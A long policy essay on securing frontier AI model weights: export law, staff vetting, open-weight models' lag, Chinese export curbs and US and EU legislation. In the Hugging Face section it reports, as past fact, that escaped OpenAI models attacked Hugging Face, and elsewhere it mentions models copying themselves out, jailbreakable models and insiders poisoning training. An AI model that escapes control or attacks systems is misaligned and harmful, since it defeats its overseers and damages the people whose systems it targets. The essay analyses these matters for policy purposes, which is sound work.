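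The rule depends on what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an employee who works directly with weights probably receives technology, while someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer probably does not, because the answer does not reveal the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has told the cloud industry since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but the deemed-export rules exempt the compiled form of a program even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

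Export law also has a gap around model weights, where theft matters most. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Without it or a special order like the one in June, a company has no clear reason under export law to keep a Chinese national away from the weights. A hawk who wants a general rule would do better to ask for weights to be listed than for more letters to individual companies.

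Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They rely on technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

AI developers would have to change the logging in particular. An aircraft manufacturer can log who opens the file with a controlled drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask the model and what it answers. The logs would also help catch an insider distilling an unreleased model.

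### Three levels of access

Just Security proposes three levels of vetting, based on the harm a person could do with their access. The employees in the table are invented.

| Access | Vetting | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, as most staff do | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people | A Brazilian designer who works on the chat application | She starts work with little delay and cannot open unreleased models |
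| Questioning unreleased models, or testing them for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking | A review of travel, contacts, and business and financial ties | A French biologist who tests whether a new model helps people make pathogens | He can run the tests, and the company logs his questions and the answers; some outputs may need a license |
| Moving raw weights or switching off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire; review of foreign influence, divided loyalties and debts; continuous checks | A Chinese-born permanent resident who maintains the storage system for the weights | She needs no export license but gets the strictest vetting |

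In the last two examples, the legal category doesn't match the risk. The June order restricted the biologist, a foreign person who could do limited damage, but not the storage engineer, who could take everything but doesn't count as a foreign person. Graded vetting is stricter with the engineer than with the biologist.

If a Chinese national on a work visa applied for the biologist's job, vetting might not be enough. The civilian export rules have exceptions for nationals of partner countries but none for Chinese nationals, so the company might need a license for him. It would submit his resume for review and keep him away from the controlled work until it got a decision. ITAR is stricter because its policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A company also cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as military data.

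Just Security concludes that developers may have to keep such employees out of some weapons tests altogether. These safety tests check whether a model could help someone kill large numbers of people. A Chinese biologist could then help improve the model but not check it for this danger. This is the one exclusion that the law already comes close to requiring, and safety advocates would bear much of the loss.

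### The SL5 draft's staffing rules

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company also assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems, and reviews the assignments each year. A separate framework document contains the detailed criteria for approving people, which might still include nationality.

The draft's rules for ordinary staff are much stricter than those in Just Security's proposal. Everyone at every level fills in a "Private SF-86," modeled on the long form Americans complete for a government security clearance. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from the fourth they must give notice of travel. The same rules would affect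 a researcher with family abroad far more than one whose family is in the United States.

In addition to vetting, Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present at all times in the protected rooms. Any sensitive operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, including at least one from the highest level. Requiring two people can reduce the risk more than vetting does. Suppose one custodian in 100 secretly works for a foreign service. Vetting that catches half of them reduces the share to one in 200. If the company pairs custodians at random, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two spies. A good spy agency would try to get its two recruits onto the same shift, which is a reason to rotate the pairs.

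The two-person rule works whatever the spy's nationality or motive, so the company doesn't have to guess about anyone's loyalty. It takes up working time, since each visit to a protected room occupies a second person. Employers who want to keep their foreign researchers will probably have to accept more lost time of this kind.

### What employers may lawfully ask

Private vetting is limited because a company cannot search intelligence files. The draft's version of the form uses only sources a private employer may legally consult.

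Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law is another obstacle to vetting candidates. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. A foreign agent who read the report would learn what the investigators knew and perhaps how they found out.

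Federal law restricts exclusion more directly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a policy against Chinese nationals would invite a claim. Immigration law separately forbids employers to refuse citizens, refugees and many permanent residents a job because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain government requirements. A company may turn someone away if a law, regulation or federal contract requires it, or if the person lacks a government clearance the job requires. A private standard such as the SL5 draft probably would not qualify.

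Grassley and Banks ask companies which roles they close to Chinese nationals. A company that names a role may be admitting to illegal discrimination, unless a law or contract requires it to close that role. Companies therefore can't adopt exclusion on their own, even if they want to. Senators who favor exclusion would have to pass a law requiring it and take responsibility for the researchers who leave.

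Just Security suggests a narrower change. Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs. The government offered developers help with vetting in a June 2026 memorandum, and it could keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would reveal less to a spy, but an honest employee whom the government had confused with someone else wouldn't see the report either, so she couldn't correct it.

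Chinese researchers have reason to take that possibility seriously. Sheehan and Zhuang recall prominent indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which did not hold up under further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the American government. A right to an independent review of an adverse recommendation would sacrifice little secrecy and might persuade some Chinese researchers that it was safe to stay.

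## Open-weight models and published research: where support divides

A company can vet every engineer who touches its weights and still publish a model for anyone to download. OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private, but in August 2025 it published those of a weaker one, gpt-oss-120b. The two practices are compatible because preventing theft lets the owner choose what to publish and when. It can, for example, wait until it has something better to sell.

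Most of the reasons for guarding weights are also reasons not to publish them. Chinese intelligence or a terrorist can use a published model as easily as a stolen one. Anyone who wants both security and openness therefore needs a rule for deciding, before release, which models are too dangerous or valuable to publish. As Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

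### How far open models trail

The value of secrecy depends partly on how soon an equally good model becomes free to download. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and uses it to measure how many months the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

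The lag looks longer if measured by one company's progress. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise enough that Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5, which begins at 155.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability separately. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because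 it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

| Source and date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure fell, but Epoch's general figure rose slightly, and its October figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's latest range. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from private tests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It concedes that open models may score lower than they should because outside hosting companies run them badly.

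The lag between closed and open models limits how much weight security can reduce misuse. If open models trail by four months, a criminal group that steals a closed model on the day of its release gets it only four months before it could download an equally good open one. If the group steals the model three months before release, it gains seven months, so unreleased models are the most worth guarding.

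Even a lag of a few months can matter. AISI regards it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A theft would shorten that time.

A model can be dangerous without being the best. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Once an open model can do this, guarding a better closed model won't prevent such attacks.

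### Reactions to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 led some people to conclude that the American lead had nearly gone. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was quite possible that Chinese developers had much better models in private. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied that China still lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

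CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, got less favorable results when it tested GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but weaker than Opus 4.8 and significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive hacking, it fell far behind the leading American models, though it beat GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

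Open models may therefore be good enough to take customers from American companies but still be well behind at the most dangerous tasks. For now, that is a bigger problem for hawks who care about market share than for safety advocates who care about hacking. This may not last. AISI warns that it cannot predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

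### Hawks for and against open models

Some hawks think America should beat Chinese open models by publishing better ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as a standard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, urged Washington in August 2026 to lower barriers to open models. These hawks accept that China can download American models because they think influencing what the rest of the world uses matters more than keeping the models from China.

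Other hawks want restrictions, but mostly on the use of Chinese models in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports their fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent, and says officials have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a license. The department had not done so by mid-October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

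Garbarino and Moolenaar, the two House chairmen, fit into both groups. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about the companies' use of Chinese open models, and in July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes them as recognizing that companies choose these models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customize. They wanted safeguards for sensitive uses, but also stronger American open models as an alternative for companies and cyber defenders. In November they called for a ban limited to federal systems.

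Airbnb replied that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers, which kept its data separate. Using American providers reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China but doesn't remove flaws hidden in the models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese models were easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones in independent tests, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

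On 24 July, four days after reports that the administration was reviving the idea of a ban, 25 companies responded with a public letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. But Google and OpenAI joined within days, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including the delivery company DoorDash.

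The signatories concede that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models aren't automatically safe, since they can be stolen or misused and may fail in ways outsiders can't see. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying. Only five months before signing, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of free-riding. These positions are consistent if OpenAI objects to how DeepSeek got the answers and not to distillation in general. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models.

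Commercial interests explain much of this divide, but not all of it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia profits from every model that needs chips, whoever makes it, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they possess. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had the same commercial reason to stay away from the letter, but only Anthropic did.

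### Safety advocates who fear release and researchers who need it

Anthropic is the best-known skeptic of publishing frontier weights. Amodei argues that more capable open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update weights after release. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities." The article reports that the White House's voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models does not yet cover open ones. A safety advocate could reasonably find it odd to spend billions guarding closed models while anyone may publish an open one without review.

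But safety research also needs open weights, because interpretability researchers outside the companies need a model's weights and closed developers rarely share them. AISI warns that release is irreversible, but says its Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its work. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes models, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, both signed the July letter. The short lag helps these researchers, because the models they can examine are only months behind the ones they most want to understand.

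Published methods raise the same difficulty. RAND gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a valuable secret, but the method came partly from researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intended, and they published it. If they had kept it secret, other companies' models would probably have been less useful and worse behaved. A company that reviewed papers to keep important methods from competitors would have had good reason to block publication. Toner's proposal that companies publish test results and guard training recipes doesn't settle such cases, because the safety method is part of the recipe.

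Publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal all the methods used to build it. Chinese developers usually publish the weights and architecture but keep their training data and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Brundage proposes nearly the reverse, guarding the weights while accepting that many methods will leak.

### Hugging Face's choice of model

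The best example of open weights helping a defender comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. The company's security staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. Those models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

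The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log never left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending itself in this way. The five Democratic senators who asked about Anthropic's foreign employees cited the incident in the same letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They warned that sudden restrictions and excessive refusals by American models would push customers toward Chinese ones.

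The incident shows that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but that model didn't have to be Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was available, though Epoch scored it at 140.8, compared with 149.9 for GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the model Hugging Face used. A better American open model might have been enough. Closed developers could also make exceptions for defenders whose identity they have checked, and OpenAI had already made its cyber model more permissive in June. But using a closed model would still have sent the secrets in the log off Hugging Face's own machines.

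Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its account serves its commercial interests. But it said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't change its defenses that quickly. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than a hospital, so its one successful defense is weak evidence of how most victims would fare.

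### Beijing's possible limits

China may not keep supplying these models. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies restricting access to the country's leading models, according to a Reuters report cited in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). The officials also considered using national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology, so Beijing has begun to worry about the same kind of theft as Washington.

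On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a license to export a model's weights or private methods if the model met any of three conditions: it used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten. By 20 October no Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, but four, including Kimi K3, had met the second. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify which ranking counts.

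The size condition would cover more models over time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion weights.

The draft leaves considerable room for openness. The commerce ministry said technology already in the public domain would be exempt and open-source projects could get automatic licenses, which let exports proceed after registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft excludes access through programming interfaces, so foreigners could still send questions to a Chinese model that runs in China. Washington's June order, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using two American models even if they never received the weights.

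The ministries took comments until 15 November (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), but the duty to register exports began at once. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form may be meant to cover open releases, since it includes exports made without a contract. It also says companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the final rule. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, not that it has decided to. The exemptions support her reading, though Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

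If China stopped publishing its best models, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones unless developers in other countries released comparable models. A stolen American model would then stay valuable for longer, so weight security would matter more. Hawks who feared dependence on Chinese models would have been right that Beijing could cut off new ones, though it could not take back those people had already downloaded. American safety researchers would also lose access to new versions of some of the most capable models they can examine.

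### What each group would give up

The table compares the limits on openness that people have said they would accept.

| Position | Openness they would give up | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| American open models should outcompete Chinese ones (AI Action Plan, Zuckerberg, the July letter) | None specified; the letter opposes premature limits | Anyone harmed by misuse of a published model |
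| Government should avoid Chinese models (Garbarino and Moolenaar) | Chinese models in federal systems, with safeguards for other sensitive uses | Agencies and companies that want cheap models |
| The most dangerous models should be state secrets (Arnold) | Publication of those models and the methods behind them | Developers, outside researchers and the public |
| Developers should not publish dangerous capabilities (Papadatos) | Open release of models with those capabilities | Open developers, and defenders who need their models |
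| Defenders and researchers need open weights (Hugging Face, EleutherAI) | None specified, although Hugging Face accepts safeguards on hosted models | Anyone harmed by misuse of a published model |

Most of these people offer to give up something they don't sell or use. Anthropic would lose little if policy followed Amodei's doubts about open weights, because it sells only closed models, and the chairmen who question Airbnb and DoorDash would not be the ones paying for more expensive replacements. AISI has more to lose, since limits on release could harm its own research. It says policy must balance the benefits of open models against security, but it has not said at what point it would give up those benefits.

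Closed developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. It admits that few models would beat the Chinese ones, be safe to publish, and pose no threat to the developers' secrets.

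Timing would also be difficult. If Chinese open models stay four months behind the frontier, an American developer that published its best model after six months would still be offering a worse model than the Chinese ones. To compete, it would have to publish its model after about three months, while still earning money from it. No frontier developer appears to have offered to do that.

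## What governments have ordered, enacted and funded

Companies rarely take on costs that their competitors can avoid, so strong security may depend on governments. Since 2024 the US government has often announced policies, ordered studies and offered help to willing companies, but it has done little to impose duties on all companies or spend public money on security.

### Biden's memorandum and the diffusion rule

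The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October, made it government policy to protect the American AI industry from foreign spies. It gave officials 90 days to recommend how the country's intelligence priorities could better cover threats to AI developers and chipmakers. Agencies had 180 days to list the most plausible ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Biden also wanted the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts," his term for things, most obviously model weights, that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use.

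These reviews were assigned to officials and placed no duties on developers. The 90-day deadline passed two days after Biden left office and the 180-day deadline three months after, so most of the work fell to the Trump administration. It is unclear how much of it officials did. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months before replacing it in June 2026. Biden had also called attracting skilled noncitizens, subject to vetting, a national security priority, but Trump's replacement has no such passage.

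The diffusion rule came closer to imposing a duty. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, mainly to control where advanced chips could go. It also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have required a license, with an exception for many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 close partners. Published weights were exempt. Because thieves would not apply for licenses, the rule could have reduced theft only indirectly, by keeping copies out of poorly protected places.

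On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted the dozens of countries that faced limits on chips. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had attacked the rule for similar reasons. The control on weights disappeared along with the limits on chips, although none of these objections was to controlling weights.

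### Trump's order and memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals mainly with the danger that hackers will use advanced AI, but also aims to protect American intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government. Agencies use a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. The developer of such a model may then let the government examine it for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump also told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for information on AI-related flaws and threats.

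The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, also had a part in several of the order's tasks, but it was absent from the government's latest AI security project, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

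Three days after the order, Trump signed a second document that deals with theft directly. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department of War, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in which they attack a company's AI systems, help vet staff, improve the security of data centers, and support research that companies cannot do alone.

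The list covers much of what people in both camps have asked for, including the tests by government hackers that Nevo wants and Mahmood would allow. Vetting help would also fill a gap that companies cannot. But the agencies do not have to provide any particular item, and the whole memorandum depends on Congress appropriating the money.

Companies may also have reasons to refuse. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as directed at developers that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer in such a dispute might hesitate to show the NSA weaknesses in its own defenses.

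The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and it is not known what companies had received by then. The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that they received nothing, because agencies may keep such work secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was preparing secret safety measures with companies. Lawmakers meanwhile complained that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc."

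The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to plan computing facilities for the national security agencies, including some for advanced AI with high security requirements. These would resemble the data centers in Nevo's proposed sprint, but they would run AI for the military and intelligence agencies rather than protect a private developer's best model. Congress would have to fund them too.

### What Congress enacted

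Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense bill (NDAA), according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The clearest federal law on AI theft is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. It directs the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, but developers do not have to follow that guidance.

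Six months earlier, members of Congress had proposed a more ambitious version, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors from the House and Senate, including Moolenaar. The table compares the House bill with the section that passed.

| | Readiness Act, as introduced | Section 6601, as enacted |
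|---|---|---|
| Thieves to guard against | Hostile states and other well-resourced attackers | Hostile states |
| What to protect | Weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights, by name | AI technologies in general |
| Government's own role | NSA says which levels of security would need substantial government involvement, and describes a hypothetical project to build the most dangerous AI in a secure government environment | Not included |
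| Deadlines | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Publication | A public version of the final report | NSA decides who should see the guidance |

Congress kept the guidance but left out the parts most likely to force a decision. Describing a hypothetical project would take few resources, but the NSA would have had to say whether private companies can protect the most dangerous models at all, which Aschenbrenner and Mahmood disagree about. The enacted section also suits hawks better than safety advocates because it leaves out criminals and terrorists. congress.wiki (2025) lists the House bill's last action as its referral to the Intelligence Committee in June 2025.

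The same defense act may eventually impose duties on some developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) adds that the standards must cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. Apollo welcomed the section partly because a malicious insider could train a military model to pursue goals its commanders never intended. A China hawk would want the same rules to keep Chinese agents out. Their cost will depend on the Pentagon's contract terms, and they won't apply to developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

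Congress also let a 2015 law expire on 30 January 2026. The law had set up voluntary sharing of cyber threat information between companies and the government, and had protected companies from lawsuits over what they shared. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that Congress was still considering whether to renew it.

### Bills on reporting and testing

The bills that followed in 2026 deal more with reporting thefts and testing models than with preventing theft. A 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed national rules on transparency and testing. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act.

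Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if someone gained unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if no harm had resulted. The discussion draft had allowed 15 days. The requirement would make thefts of weights easier to count, but thefts of methods could still go unreported. It would probably not have covered OpenAI's 2023 breach or the files Linwei Ding took, since neither involved weights. The bill gives the office that would receive the reports no money and no power to demand documents from the developer. It would, however, require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

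Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants a larger role for the NSA. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the agency access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A year of fines at that minimum would total $36.5 million, less than half the reported cost of training GPT-4, so a rich developer might choose to pay.

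Warner's bill could make theft easier if the NSA received its own copies of the weights, because spies would have one more target, and it would hold every American developer's models. The bill's wording seems to let the NSA examine each model on the developer's machines instead.

The direct security help in Warner's bill is voluntary. An expert board would recommend cybersecurity measures and ways to judge the risk from employees with access to AI systems. The NSA would also run a pilot program for at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats, but only with American companies that supply AI to the government. The bill bars the program from setting standards for developers.

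| Proposal | Main provision on weights | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | NSA writes a playbook against theft | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Introduced June 2025; Congress enacted a weaker version as section 6601 |
| Great American AI Act | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days | None, as a discussion draft | Core introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
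| FRONTIER Act | Report unauthorized access within 72 hours | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Introduced July 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA access before release; voluntary advice on security | Warner, a Democrat | Introduced 2026 |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill (S. 5601) | Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they prevent theft | One Republican, one Democrat | Introduced September 2026 |

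None of these proposals appears to require a developer to reach a particular level of protection, such as RAND's SL3 or SL4.

### Duties in California and Europe

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable measures against unauthorized access. The measures had to suit the risks and take sophisticated attackers into account. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, mostly because of its rules on liability and testing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

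A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. They must then follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer decides what to promise, so a company that promises little can comply easily. SB 53 also requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell the state if Chinese intelligence quietly copied a model.

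The FRONTIER Act would close that gap, but it would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including SB 53. Whether developers had to keep their promises about weights would then depend on how strictly the Commerce Department enforced the federal law.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to have adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings that house them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, suggests how to meet this duty. Developers that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also encrypt unreleased weights, run background checks on people with access to them, and guard against a model copying itself to outside computers. They must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic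 and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

The European standard of "adequate" security is vague, and a developer may be able to satisfy the code without planning for a top-priority operation by a foreign state. The code's security commitment also doesn't cover models less capable than one anyone can already download. But under the law, the European Commission can decide that a developer's security is inadequate, and from August 2026 it was due to be able to fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. No American agency has such a power over private developers in general.

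### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. On 30 September 2026 he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and details of their defenses. He wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, in French translation) that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. It is not publicly known whether they later answered Khanna.

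The letters required little of Khanna, and as a member of the minority he could not compel a reply. In 2024 he had joined other California Democrats in Congress in opposing SB 1047, which would have legally required good security. They objected to other parts of the bill, but he helped defeat the one measure that might have given him a stronger tool than a letter. If Democrats renew the committee in January and make him chairman, he may be able to issue subpoenas.

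A White House order could also hinder him. On 20 November, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials consider privileged. A developer that had let the NSA test its defenses might have to leave the results out of its answer to Congress.

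Khanna also asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American developers in slowing down until safeguards caught up, but none replied by his deadline of 22 September. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reports that he then wrote to ask them about self-improving AI, emergency shutdown mechanisms and independent inspections. In the same letters he accused them of illicit distillation and of supporting China's military. Khanna thus wants to keep American models from these companies and to negotiate limits on AI with their government. These aims are compatible, but the companies have little reason to tell him their safety plans when he accuses them of stealing.

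### Spies, staff and public money

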